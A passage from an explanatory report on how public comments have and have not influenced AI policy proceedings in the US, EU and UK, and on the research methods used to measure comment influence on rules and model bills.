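- **Falsely attributed comments:** people should be able to report a comment sent in their name, even after the deadline, and ask the agency to remove it or hide the name.

If an agency relies on a comment that it knows a computer wrote or someone falsely signed, it should say so in the final rule. The advice on false names is still sound. Flagging everything that software wrote is harder to defend now, since it would treat the nurse's letter like a bot's. California's test, which asks whether a real person is behind the comment, is better.

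### Running an honest campaign

Each person should see and approve the final letter before it goes out under their name. The organiser should email them a copy and keep a record of when and how they agreed. If an agency then contacts the senders, the organiser can produce these records instead of suggesting that the senders forgot they had agreed. A group that hires a contractor should write these requirements into the contract, along with the right to show the records to the agency.

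A form letter should name the group that organised it and any outside funder, and disclose whether AI helped write it. Officials will usually recognise a campaign even without this disclosure, and a federal agency isn't supposed to count comments as votes, so organisers have less reason to worry that disclosure will lead officials to discount the letters.

A campaign group should ask its supporters a specific question, such as what an AI system did at their workplace, when it happened and what it cost to put right. Asking them to add something personal is not enough. Balla and colleagues note that when the campaign group MoveOn organised letters about mercury pollution, participants commonly added that the EPA should "do its job". Supporters with nothing specific to report can sign one joint letter, which an agency can read in minutes and which is openly a group statement. The group should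 file its technical arguments separately, under its own name.

Organisers should not use AI to make one letter look like many. AI told to make a letter sound personal may invent a job, a sick child or an accident, and knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency can be a crime. The signer should check every detail in the letter before sending it.

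## What comments have done in AI proceedings

Few AI proceedings have ended in a binding rule, so there is rarely an official document explaining which comments mattered. The next best evidence comes from comparing what commenters asked for with what officials later did.

### Who comments, and with what evidence

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI from ten agencies. Of the 13,698 comments, they dropped 10,452 that were under two pages long, most of them from individuals. After they removed form letters and unreadable files, 2,664 remained. A language model extracted the sources each comment cited, and the researchers sorted these into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites. More than half of the 26,540 citations were to websites and about a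 fifth to research articles.

The study's main regression allows for the length of each comment. These are its estimates for a comment of typical length:

| Commenter | Sources cited | Compared with companies |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 2.5 | 0.6 times |
| Companies | 4.0 | – |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 | 1.7 times |
| Government bodies | 8.6 | 2.2 times |
| Civil society groups | 9.3 | 2.3 times |
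| Universities | 9.6 | 2.4 times |

The differences among the last four groups could be due to chance, but the gap between them and companies probably isn't. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as companies did. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as companies did, which suggests that companies leave legal arguments to the associations that represent them.

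About 56% of commenters cited their own organisation's work at least once, and 38 of them produced 55% of all self-citations: 13 civil society groups, ten companies, nine universities and six trade associations. The researchers had expected companies to cite themselves most, as food companies did in an earlier study of public health consultations, but they found no reliable difference between types of commenter. When companies cited their own papers, 64% were preprints, which have not been through peer review, compared with 39% for universities.

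Tran and colleagues looked for "information capture", in which an industry gains control over regulators by overwhelming them with technical material. They found little sign that comments alone work this way, since companies supplied less evidence than most other commenters. They don't conclude that AI companies lack influence, because companies can also lobby, testify to Congress and speak to the press. They also did not measure whether officials used any of the sources that commenters supplied.

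The number of citations is also a poor measure of what a developer can tell an agency. A log of safety incidents or unpublished test results could be the most useful thing in a docket without citing anything. Because civil society groups cite many kinds of sources, the researchers describe them as "honest brokers" who widen officials' choices. But a group can cite 30 sources that all support one position, and the study did not examine how commenters used their citations.

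### The AI Action Plan

The White House science office took suggestions for its AI Action Plan from 6 February to 15 March 2025. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, published 10,068 responses on its official page, *Comments Received in Response to*, after staff removed duplicates and irrelevant submissions.

In *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard Kennedy School working paper, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) read 45 responses closely and used a language model to classify the whole set. Only 16 came from large technology companies. The paper appeared in June, a month before the plan, so it covers what people wanted but couldn't assess whether the plan adopted it. IAPP later compared the plan with 755 comments from organisations. The table combines the two analyses with the text of the plan.

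| Request | Some of those who made it | In the plan? |
|---|---|---|
| AI education and training for workers | Carnegie Mellon, Amazon, Google | Yes |
| More electricity and data centres | Amazon, Microsoft | Yes, with faster permits |
| Keep the voluntary risk framework of NIST, the federal standards institute | Microsoft, IBM, Workday | Yes, but without references to misinformation, diversity or climate change |
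| Stronger export controls | Anthropic | Yes |
| Federal override of state AI laws | OpenAI, Meta, Google, venture capital firms | In part |
| Required national security tests of frontier models | Anthropic | Tests, but no requirement |
| Bias audits and ways for people to seek redress | The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights | No |
| A federal privacy law | Many organisations | No |
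| Copyright protection against AI training | Nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals | No |

Technology companies got much of what they wanted from the AI Action Plan. Georgetown Law's *Trump Administration Unveils AI Action Plan* calls the opening section, on removing regulation, the plan's biggest gift to the industry. But this is weak evidence that the companies' comments shaped the plan, because President Trump had ordered it on 23 January and set its aims before anyone commented. The invitation to comment already said the plan would sustain American "AI dominance" and keep unnecessary burdens off private companies.

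A policy can also easily match a broad request. Almost everyone favours training workers, and the Biden administration had already promised it. Large companies could also make their case in meetings, which leave no record in the docket.

The two analyses even differ on where one idea came from. The White House told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when they award discretionary funding, and IAPP lists this as an idea that came mainly from the administration. Carvão and colleagues found that Google, Meta, OpenAI and several investors had asked for federal law to override state AI laws. IAPP was looking for trends across 755 organisations, so a request from a few very large companies may not have counted as one.

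When a policy adopts an unusual request, that is better evidence of a comment's influence than when it adopts a popular one. True Ventures, a venture capital firm, proposed an "AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center", through which companies would warn each other about security threats. In the plan, the White House told the Department of Homeland Security to create a body with the same name. Banks and power companies already have such centres, so officials may have thought of it themselves or heard it from someone else. True Ventures also wanted limits on developers' legal liability, which the plan did not include.

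Copyright was the main concern of most individuals who commented, but the plan does not mention it. At the plan's launch, Trump argued that copyright enforcement should not hold back innovation. The White House was free to leave the subject out without explanation.

### The FCC and state AI laws

In the plan, the White House also told the Federal Communications Commission to examine whether state AI regulations interfere with its work. Its chairman, Brendan Carr, promised to support the plan's priorities. In September 2025 the commission raised the question in two proceedings on obstacles to building networks, one for cables and one for wireless equipment. Section 253 of the Communications Act lets the commission override state and local rules that prohibit a telecommunications service, either outright or in effect.

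Trade groups supported the idea. INCOMPAS, which represents telecommunications and internet companies, wanted the FCC to consider state limits on using AI for network management, fraud prevention and permits. It called the approach "targeted" because it would not regulate AI models in general, according to Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC* (2026). The CPAC Foundation, a conservative group, went further in the wireless proceeding, arguing that state requirements for AI studies, audits or disclosures could amount to indirect bans. Frontier AI laws consist largely of such requirements, but they apply to developers, not phone companies.

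Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, including two Republicans, replied in December 2025. In Arizona, California and other states' *Reply Comments* (2025), they argued that Section 253 covers the transmission of information, while AI is software that uses the network. They cited a court decision that the FCC cannot override state law in an area it has no power to regulate. They also pointed out that the FCC had not defined AI, and neither had their opponents INCOMPAS and the US Chamber of Commerce, whose filings gave examples ranging from spam detection to managing staff. The attorneys general concluded that nobody could tell which state laws were at risk. If involving AI were enough to bring a law within the FCC's reach, they wrote, the FCC could stop a state court from disciplining a lawyer whose brief cited cases invented by AI.

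INCOMPAS had a reasonable concern, since a state law banning automated fraud detection could make a phone network worse. The attorneys general replied that the FCC can override a law only if that law actually or effectively prohibits a service, and that the notice identified no such effect.

In January 2026, 19 states, including California and Colorado, used their *Reply Comments* (2026) to make nearly the same case in the wireless proceeding. This filing had more legal weight because the wireless proceeding was a proposed rule, while the cable one was still an inquiry. The FCC will therefore have to answer the states' significant objections if it finalises its AI provisions. The FCC had also asked commenters for legal theories that would let it override state AI laws, which the states treated as an admission that Congress had not given it that power.

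Telecompetitor reported that associations of mayors, cities and counties also filed opposing comments, arguing that a general AI law for banks, hospitals and shops does not become telecommunications regulation just because phone companies also use AI. In their opposing comments, EPIC (2026) and two other advocacy groups pointed to Congress's repeated refusal to override state AI laws.

The FCC turned the cable inquiry into a proposed rule in June 2026. According to its announcement, the rule targets excessive delays, fees and other barriers to construction (FCC, 2026). All three commissioners approved the proposal, though Gomez urged a careful balance between network companies and local governments (*Statement of Commissioner Anna Gomez*, 2026). Replies were due on 5 November (Davis Wright Tremaine, *FCC Proposes National Standards for Wireline Access to Rights-of-Way*, 2026). The attorneys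 general may have discouraged the commission from pursuing AI laws in that docket, but permits and fees were its main concern from the beginning, so its emphasis on them in June is weak evidence that the attorneys general influenced it.

A third proceeding could matter more to frontier AI laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the FCC to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. Carr announced that the commission would take this up (Roy, *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says*, 2025), and in January he referred to a 90-day deadline for opening the proceeding (Broadband Breakfast, *CES2026*, 2026). It does not appear to have opened. If it opens, the FCC will have to find a legal basis for overriding the publication and reporting duties in California, New York and Illinois, and the attorneys general have already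 drafted much of the case against it.

### The FTC's statement on accuracy

The same executive order gave the FTC 90 days to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make AI companies alter truthful outputs. The commission published a draft on 1 July 2026, more than three months late. Under the draft, a company could be deceiving customers if it steers a model's answers toward an ideological goal without telling them. The draft used Colorado's AI Act as its example of a state law that federal rules would override, according to the commission's press release (FTC, 2026).

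National Law Review's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering* (2026) reports that a company could not satisfy the FTC by mentioning the steering in its terms of service, and that obeying a state law would not automatically excuse the company. The draft therefore creates a risk for AI companies but also gives them an argument against state laws. In *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, Moriarty (2026) found the draft fairly aggressive toward companies but without a serious argument for overriding state law.

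The draft also criticised a Colorado provision on algorithmic discrimination that, according to Westword's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, the state's legislators had already repealed. A commenter could show this with one citation, and the FTC would look careless if it kept the criticism.

Other opponents argued that the government would be regulating speech if it judged which answers were accurate, and that this could violate the First Amendment, Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Inquiry into AI ‘Ideological Bias’ Draws First Amendment Objections* (2026) reported when comments closed. The consultant Noah Kenney, who also commented, expected the statement to work through "signaling and pressure" instead of legal force. If so, the FTC gets most of the effect from a draft and has little reason to finish it. It is not clear whether the commission has since adopted a final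 version. In late November, EPIC was still fighting federal efforts to override state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast.

### The Commerce Department's reporting rule

The Commerce Department's proposal of September 2024 is the closest the federal government has come to a binding rule on frontier developers. Companies that planned to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, or that had a very large computing cluster, would have had to notify the department every quarter. The department would then have sent them questions about the training, the protection of model weights and the results of safety tests, and they would have had 30 days to answer.

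The department asked for comments on the quarterly schedule, on how it should collect and store such sensitive information, and on the thresholds. Industry groups wanted less frequent reports and firmer protection for confidential data. Opponents of the rule also doubted that the Defense Production Act allowed a permanent reporting duty in peacetime.

These arguments did not decide the outcome. Comments closed on 11 October 2024, Trump won the election less than four weeks later, and on his first day in office he revoked the executive order that had called for the rule. There is no sign of a final rule, so the department never had to answer the comments. The opponents got the result they wanted, but they would probably have got it even if they had filed nothing. A study that scored commenters by comparing their requests with the outcome would still count them as successful.

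Supporters of the rule lost mainly because of timing. The department took more than ten months after President Biden's order to publish a proposal, which left about four months to read the comments and publish a final rule before a possible change of president.

### California's expert report

The working group behind California's report on frontier AI published a draft on 18 March 2025 and accepted feedback for three weeks. It received more than 60 responses and published the final version on 17 June. Because the group was advising the governor rather than making a rule, it was not required to answer the feedback.

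Some commenters warned of a shortage of auditors, which Assembly staff later discussed when S.B. 53 briefly included an audit requirement. The experts still recommended independent assessment in their final report, so the warning may have affected the bill more than the report.

The experts also updated the report with evidence unrelated to the feedback. In the spring of 2025, leading developers reported that their newest models had come closer to being able to help someone make a biological weapon, and the experts cited these reports as a sign that the risks were growing. Some of the changes between the two versions therefore did not come from the 60 responses.

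### A code in Brussels and a consultation in London

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is easier to study because its independent chairs published three drafts before the final text. An initial consultation drew about 430 submissions, and roughly 1,000 people and organisations then discussed the drafts.

| Subject | Earlier draft | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security commitments | 16 (March 2025) | 10 |
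| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that developers must assess (November 2024) | Not among the four risks that every developer must assess |
| Outside evaluation of the riskiest models | Required, with exceptions (March 2025) | Required, with exceptions |

The four remaining risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies had asked for a shorter, simpler code, and civil rights groups had objected when the chairs downgraded discrimination, so the companies did better on these points. But the chairs merged some commitments, so they removed less than the drop from 16 to 10 suggests. They also kept outside evaluation, which companies disliked. One exception, for developers that search for a qualified evaluator and fail to find one, addresses the same shortage of evaluators that commenters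 raised in California.

Two watchdog groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in April 2025 that the chairs had held special workshops with AI developers while most other participants had far less access. The code was voluntary, so developers could also refuse to sign it, which gave the chairs a stronger reason to listen to them than any comment could. Meta did refuse, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

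In Britain, commenters did better against the technology companies. In December 2024 the government proposed letting AI developers train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out, and called this its preferred option. More than 11,500 people and organisations responded. Among those who used the online form, 88% wanted developers to get a licence in every case, and 3% chose the government's option. In March 2026 the government said it no longer had a preferred option.

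The responses probably contributed to this, but they were not the only pressure. Musicians such as Elton John and Paul McCartney campaigned against the plan, newspapers ran a joint protest on their front pages, and the House of Lords repeatedly voted to add protections for artists to a data bill. The 88% does not measure British opinion, because people whose income depends on copyright had the most reason to respond. The government retreated, but it did not adopt the licensing rule they wanted.

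Artists wrote to the White House about the same problem in the same months and got no response. One likely reason for the difference is that British ministers had published a specific proposal that opponents could try to defeat, and then needed votes in Parliament for related legislation. The White House had proposed nothing on copyright and did not need anyone's vote to publish its plan.

### Whether governments listen to citizens

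*Lost in Translation* (Moreno and colleagues, 2025) compared public consultations on AI in Australia, Colombia and the United States and found that none of the governments had established a real dialogue with its citizens. Officials did little to publicise the consultations or attract a wide range of people, fewer than 1% of the population took part in each country, and governments responded to little of what they heard. The study's recommendations include wider outreach, regular online forums and public replies to comments.

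A consultation can work well with a few hundred respondents if they include people the policy would affect and people who understand the technology, so the 1% figure is less serious than it sounds. The 10,068 responses to the AI Action Plan request came from about 0.003% of Americans, and that was a very large response for a federal AI proceeding. A better criticism is that officials did little to find people who would not otherwise have heard about the consultation.

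The finding about replies is harder to dismiss. When officials publish no reply, commenters can't tell whether they were misunderstood, overruled or never read, and they have no official reasoning to challenge. Silence does not prove that officials ignored the comments, since a government may use a comment without acknowledging it. But replying need not take much work. An agency can group thousands of letters by theme and write one answer to each theme, as the EPA does with form letters. The White House could have answered more than 9,000 people with a paragraph on copyright.

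## Measuring whether comments change rules

A federal agency normally publishes a rule first as a proposal and later in final form. Most researchers who study the influence of comments compare the two texts. They code what each commenter asked for, check whether the final rule moved in that direction, and count the matches for each type of commenter.

Suppose the invented AI office in the earlier worked example drops its demand for a full report within 24 hours and adopts the developer's schedule, with a short notice within 24 hours and a full report within 15 days. A researcher would record a success, but the developer's comment may have had nothing to do with the change. The office's staff may have seen the problem themselves, or White House reviewers may have insisted on the new schedule. Other commenters may have asked for the same schedule, a possibility that *Public Comments’ Influence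 on Science Use in U.S. Rulemaking* (Costa, Desmarais and Hird, 2019) calls a principal challenge for this kind of research.

Measured success also depends on what commenters choose to ask for. A developer that has heard the office will relax the deadline can ask for that and be counted as successful. A safety group that asks for a public register of all incidents, and gets a register of the serious ones, may be counted as unsuccessful even though it changed the rule more. If the group had only asked the office to keep the 24-hour notice, and the office kept it, a researcher who counts changes would give the group no credit.

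The comparison also misses influence that came before the proposal. If a cloud computing company had persuaded the office a year earlier to leave cloud providers out, the proposal would not mention them and the company would have no reason to request a change. Susan Webb Yackee's *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying* (2012) argues that groups lobby early to keep subjects off agencies' agendas as well as to shape proposals.

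### Who gets what they ask for

Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, studied almost 1,700 comments on 40 fairly obscure rules that four federal agencies issued between 1994 and 2001. They found that only business commenters influenced the content of final rules, and that business had more influence when it filed a larger share of the comments. Earlier researchers had found little sign of a business advantage. Businesses sent 57% of the comments and public interest groups only 6%, or roughly 100 letters, so any influence those groups had would have been hard to detect.

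Wendy Wagner, who led the earlier study of air toxics rules, found more mixed results in a larger project, *Deliberative Rulemaking* (Wagner, West and colleagues, 2021). It examined 125 rules from three agencies between the early 1980s and 2009. Law students coded the agencies' replies to significant comments, which was much quicker than reading every letter, but the results depend on which comments the agencies chose to discuss and how they described them.

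| | EPA rules on chemical testing | Workplace rules of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 38 | 39 |
| Industry's share of comments | 89% | 66% |
| Agency's response | Rejected 56% of comments, accepted 24%, rest unclear | Rejected most comments on health rules; accepted nearly two for each one it rejected on safety rules |
| Direction of changes | 91% looser, where the coders could tell | 51% stricter, 42% looser |

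The EPA rejected most industry comments even though nobody filed opposing ones. One explanation is that its scientists judged the comments on their merits. In one rule, they made the testing requirements stricter than the version they had worked out with industry. Another is that companies had already won what they most wanted, since 87% of the recorded contacts took place outside the comment period and the EPA often negotiated its proposals with them. Comments could therefore have a low success rate whether industry had little influence or a great deal.

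At OSHA, by contrast, changes leaned slightly towards stricter rules, although industry filed two-thirds of the comments. The agency may have discounted the imbalance. In three rules the researchers studied closely, it accepted far more points than it rejected from academics and nonprofits, but accepted and rejected industry's points about equally often.

In *Who Really Shapes SEC Rules?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), Downing, Pündrich and Voelcker describe a way to see part of what happens before the comment period on rules from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. They used a Google language model to extract about 395,000 positions from more than 65,000 letters on 417 rules, then compared each position with both the proposed rule and the outcome.

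Companies agreed with the SEC's draft text 64% of the time, and individual investors 39%. On the same question, companies were 7.9 percentage points more likely than the average commenter to agree with the proposal. That lead shrank to 1.2 points on provisions the SEC adopted, and companies were 8.8 points less likely than average to be on the winning side when it dropped a provision. Someone who looked only at the changes made after the comment period would conclude that companies were losing ground, and would miss how much more they had agreed with the draft to begin with.

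Individual investors did best when the SEC dropped a provision. The researchers suggest that an agency facing strong objections may find it easier to drop a provision than to rewrite it, since a major rewrite can require a new proposal. Companies that met with SEC officials were 7.2 points more likely to agree with the proposal. But everyone wrote their letters after reading the proposal, so some of the agreement with it could come from companies toning down their demands to fit what the SEC seemed willing to accept.

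None of these counts measures the size of a change well, because a corrected date can count as much as a deleted requirement. In a government survey that Wagner and colleagues cite, 49 of 52 agency offices said comments had led to at least some substantive changes, though officials have an obvious reason to say so. When the political scientist Marissa Golden studied about ten rules in detail, she found only one change to the core of a policy.

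### Matching the words

Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues (2024), in *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking*, collected 264,709 comments on rules that seven agencies wrote under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that followed the financial crisis. They linked 52,672 of the comments to 5,869 organisations whose finances they could look up. Software then counted the words in phrases of ten or more words that appeared in both a comment and the final rule but not in the proposal, so quoting the proposal did not raise a comment's score.

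Wealthier organisations commented more often, and agencies used more of their wording. Organisations with more members had no such advantage. Technical and legal language explained a large part of the link between wealth and success, while campaign donations and lobbying budgets explained little of it. According to The Regulatory Review's *When Money Talks, Agencies Listen*, companies worth more than $10 billion used around 1,000 technical terms in a comment, and smaller ones used about 100. Each legal citation in a comment was associated with about 14 more words shared with the final rule.

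Libgober and Rashin found that most comments to financial regulators supply information and few make threats, which fits the role of technical language. If officials respond mainly to analysis they can use, money helps by paying for people who can write it. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest legal help for poorer organisations and doubt that limits on campaign donations would do much at this stage.

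Their measure has several weaknesses. An agency and a commenter may both have copied a phrase from a third document, as the researchers acknowledge. As in Dwidar's studies, longer comments have more words to match, and they also tend to contain more technical terms. The researchers also counted words in the preamble, where the agency gives its reasons. An agency that repeats a company's argument at length before rejecting it would therefore raise that company's score.

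The preamble was still worth including because it can reveal deletions. If an agency deletes a requirement at a commenter's request, the binding text gains no words for the software to match. Carpenter and colleagues found such a case when they read their highest-scoring comments. The rating agency Standard & Poor's had asked the SEC to drop a duty to track whether certain debts were paid off, and the SEC dropped it and cited the comment as a reason. Another high-scoring comment came from Occupy the SEC, a consumer group, which persuaded the commission to close a loophole for banks' top employees. These checks show that the highest scores often reflect real changes, but they are weaker evidence about the thousands of comments with middling scores.

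### Cited is not the same as heeded

Agencies must answer significant comments, even those they reject. An agency may mention a comment because it took the advice or because its lawyers expect the commenter to sue.

Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) distinguished between agencies citing comments and changing rules in a study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. As Tran and colleagues summarise it, roughly two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments that they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies do this because they want a record they can defend in court while keeping their freedom to decide.

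The two-thirds figure is not a failure rate, because some commenters may have supported the proposal and wanted no change. Others may have obtained a clarification in the preamble, which companies can rely on even though it doesn't alter the binding text. A comment can also change the evidence behind a rule. For one major EPA rule, Costa, Desmarais and Hird compared the wording of comments with the research the EPA cited in its cost-benefit analysis. Members of Congress and industry groups had the strongest effect on which research the agency used, though the ranking might differ for other rules.

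Two studies of SEC rules after Dodd-Frank, both described by Carpenter and colleagues, used different measures and reached different conclusions. Ban and You (2019) found that the SEC was more likely to name organisations with more lobbying resources in a final rule's preamble. Rashin (2020) examined thousands of comments and found no apparent link between an organisation's resources and the policy changes it secured. The studies also used different samples, which may explain part of the disagreement. But the results would also make sense if resources help an organisation get named in the preamble more reliably than they help it change the rule.

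Downing and his co-authors found the same gap for academics, auditors and lawyers, whom the SEC cited far more often than their success would predict. They think the commission uses expert letters to explain decisions it made for other reasons. If a university centre tells its funders how many times a final rule cited its comment, that count may reflect how useful the agency found the centre's name rather than how much the comment changed the rule.

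### From whole rules to single obligations

A long rule can contain hundreds of separate obligations, and an agency may keep, rewrite or delete each one. In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) therefore compared individual obligations, such as a requirement to test emissions every month or to keep records for a set time.

Fan and Yao started with 786,197 comments to the EPA from 2010 to 2022, then chose 36 rules, favouring those that had drawn the most attention. Those rules had 70,075 comments with readable text. Software picked out sentences that impose obligations, and OpenAI's GPT-5 checked them and matched comments to the obligations they addressed. Fan and Yao each read samples of the results without seeing the software's answers, and largely agreed with them. Seven rules yielded no usable obligations, leaving 29 rules with 12,243 proposed obligations.

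Commenters addressed 684 of these, or 5.6%. At least five commenters addressed 168 of them, and the EPA reworded, substantially changed or dropped 69.0% of those before the final rule, compared with 51.5% of the others. The difference persisted when Fan and Yao counted each set of near-identical form letters once.

The EPA also makes many revisions without prompting from commenters. Of the roughly 6,300 obligations it revised, only 116, fewer than 2%, had five or more commenters. Fan and Yao suggest that White House review, second thoughts among technical staff, legal deadlines and the threat of lawsuits account for most of the rest.

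The 17.5-point gap could itself come from differences between rules. Here is an invented example with two rules of 100 obligations each:

| | Obligations with many comments | Of these, revised | Obligations with few or no comments | Of these, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 80 | 64 (80%) | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| Rule B | 20 | 6 (30%) | 80 | 24 (30%) |
| Both rules | 100 | 70 (70%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |

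Within each rule, the agency revised the obligations that drew many comments exactly as often as the others. Combining the two rules produces a 30-point gap in revision rates between these groups. Perhaps the agency wrote Rule A in a hurry, so that rule both drew more comments and needed more revisions.

To deal with this problem, Fan and Yao compared obligations only with others in the same rule and reported the result as an odds ratio. The odds are the number of revised obligations divided by the number left unchanged. In Rule A, the odds are 64 to 16 for heavily addressed obligations and 16 to 4 for the others. Both equal 4, so the odds ratio is 1, meaning no association. With both rules combined, the ratio is 3.5.

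In the EPA data, the odds of revision were about 2.1 times as high for heavily addressed obligations as for less-addressed ones. When obligations are compared within single rules, the odds ratio falls to 1.54, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.83 to 2.87. If the EPA revised 51.5% of the less-addressed obligations in a rule, a ratio of 1.54 would mean that it revised about 62% of the heavily addressed ones, with an interval from about 47% to 75%. The result is compatible with a small negative effect, no effect or a large positive one, so it doesn't show that comments are useless.

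Comparing obligations within a rule could also understate the influence of comments. If many objections persuade an agency to rethink an entire rule, its staff may rewrite provisions that nobody mentioned, so the ones that drew many comments don't stand out. The overall gap may overstate that influence for a different reason.

Libgober and Rashin also found large differences between rules, with legal threats clustered on certain financial rules. In the one rule they examined closely, the features that attracted threats came from the problem Congress had assigned to the agency. Researchers who ignored this might attribute effects of the statute to the commenters' tactics.

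Fan and Yao also checked whether it mattered if comments supported or opposed an obligation. The EPA revised 62.3% of obligations that at least one commenter opposed and 68.3% of those that at least one supported, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fan and Yao read this as evidence that the agency doesn't simply follow the more numerous side. The evidence is limited, though, because they measured whether the EPA changed an obligation but not in which direction. An obligation that companies opposed could have become stricter and still counted as revised. Some obligations also appear in both groups because they had both supporters and opponents.

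### Where software misjudges a change

Fan and Yao sorted the revisions with software that scores how similar two passages are. A score of 0.95 or more counted as no change, 0.85 to 0.95 as a light edit, 0.55 to 0.85 as a substantial change, and anything lower as a deletion. They then coded 150 pairs of obligations by hand, asking whether a company would have to behave differently under the final text.

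The software did badly at telling light edits from substantial changes. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, it agreed with the human coding at 0.137, while the two readers agreed with each other at 0.816. Of the 116 heavily addressed obligations that it had classed as edited or changed, the software labeled 58 as light edits, while the readers labeled 15 that way. The software missed about half of the substantial changes.

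Some invented AI rules show how this happens:

| Proposed text | Final text | Change in wording | Change in duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report an incident within 72 hours | Report an incident within 15 days | Small | Large |
| Covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Covers models trained with more than 10^27 operations | One digit | Could exempt most developers |
| A developer shall notify the Office of each incident | The Office must receive notice of every incident from the developer concerned | Large | None |

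A researcher's technical choices can affect the results as much as the software does. When Fan and Yao counted an obligation as preserved only if it stayed in the same numbered section, the share of substantially changed obligations rose from 27.4% to 61.8%. The EPA often renumbers provisions without changing anything else, so most of that increase probably doesn't reflect real changes to the obligations.

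After the correction by hand, organisations made up most of the commenters on 13 of the 15 lightly edited obligations and on 57 of the 100 that changed substantially, which runs against the idea that organised groups win the big changes. But Fan and Yao guessed which commenters were organisations from the comment titles, because the government's download omits that field. Under a stricter test, organisations were the majority on only four obligations, too few to compare.

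Carpenter and colleagues' method of matching long phrases seldom finds a match by accident, but like other word-matching measures it misses paraphrases. It would also miss the change in the 72-hour example, because a commenter who wins "15 days" contributes only two words, too few for a long-phrase match.

### How far the findings apply to AI

Researchers can't yet repeat these studies on AI rules because the studies need many pairs of proposed and final rules, and very few exist for AI. Some of the 40 AI proceedings that Tran and colleagues examined were requests for information, which have no proposed text to compare with what the government later published. Even with 29 EPA rules, the result within rules was uncertain, so statistics are unlikely to show whether comments changed a single rule, such as New York's first regulation under the RAISE Act.

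Studies that compare proposed and final texts usually leave out proposals that agencies never finished. They would miss the Commerce Department's 2024 plan to make developers report large training runs, which lapsed after the election. The SEC researchers counted dropped provisions as well as adopted ones, which would suit AI better. At the FCC, there is often no proposed text to compare. Only 11.4% of the first notices it published between 1990 and 2007 contained the text of a specific proposal, according to Wagner and colleagues. When the commission asked about state AI laws in 2025, it had not defined AI.

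The EPA's chemical testing rules are probably the closest of the older cases to state rules on frontier AI. The agency required companies to test their own products, and the companies knew far more about the technical subject than officials did. If New York's new office works the same way, developers will settle much of the content with it in advance, and the number of comments it later accepts will be a poor measure of their influence.

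AI attracts much more outside attention than the EPA testing rules did. Public interest groups took no part in 31 of those 38 rules, whereas civil society groups and universities file some of the best-sourced comments in AI proceedings. OSHA's rules may be a better guide to AI rules that divide organised groups, such as rules on hiring software, because at least one labour group commented on 87% of them.

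The finding about wealth in financial rulemaking is harder to apply to AI. AI companies may have a smaller advantage in technical argument than banks did because nonprofits and universities submit well-sourced comments, but the largest developers have test results that nobody else has.

Political changes could make older averages a poor guide to how comments affect rules now. In EPA rules proposed from 2010 to 2012, the agency revised obligations that comments addressed heavily 35 percentage points more often than other obligations. In rules proposed from 2019 to 2022, it revised them 18 percentage points less often, though that figure rests on only 12 obligations. Federal AI policy has changed sharply between administrations, so the relationship between comments and revisions may be no more stable for AI rules.

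If an AI rule matches what companies wanted, that wouldn't prove regulatory capture, because an agency may side with one group when that group has the better case. Tran and colleagues cite Carpenter's argument on this point, and the SEC researchers make it too.

For a single AI rule, a careful reading by hand is more useful than a success rate. Before the final rule comes out, the reader can list every request, note who else made it, and collect earlier drafts and meeting records. Once the rule is final, the reader can check whether each requested change would make a company act differently and why the agency made it. If only one commenter asked for quarterly counts of minor incidents, the agency adopted them, and its explanation relied on that commenter's data, the comment very probably mattered. No commenter can claim much credit for a longer deadline that 40 of them requested and an earlier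 draft already contained.

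## Telling whether a model bill shaped a law

A group that wrote a model bill can compare its draft with the law that passed, much as researchers compare proposed and final rules. If the two share wording, somebody probably copied, but the group still has to find out who copied whom and what legislators would have done without the model bill.

### How software finds copied text

The simplest method is to break both documents into short overlapping sequences of words and count the sequences they share. Software often reduces words to their roots first, so that "walked" and "walking" both become "walk" and a change of tense doesn't prevent a match.

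Another method compares how often each word appears in the two texts, ignoring word order. The result, called cosine similarity, runs from 0 for no shared words to 1 for the same words in the same proportions. It works well for finding bills on the same subject but can't show whether anyone copied a particular passage.

Alignment keeps the order of the words and tolerates small edits. Smith and Waterman designed the usual algorithm in 1981 to compare genetic sequences. It lines up two texts word by word, adds points for each match, and subtracts points for each mismatch and each "gap", a word with no partner in the other text. An alignment ends when its score falls to zero, and another can then begin, so the software finds the best-matching passage even if the rest of the two bills differs completely. Linder, Desmarais and colleagues (2018), in *Text as Policy*, added 3 points for a match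 and subtracted 2 for a mismatch and 3 for a gap. Earlier researchers had found that these values worked best on 165 bills that experts had labelled by hand.

Bills also contain many standard phrases that are not evidence of copying. Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp, who traced ideas through Congress, had people label which matches were boilerplate, then trained software to remove them. Linder and colleagues instead lowered the score of any match that resembled those in a random sample of 1,000 others.

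### Two comparisons by hand

Suppose a safety group publishes a model clause and two states then pass laws on the same subject. All three texts are invented.

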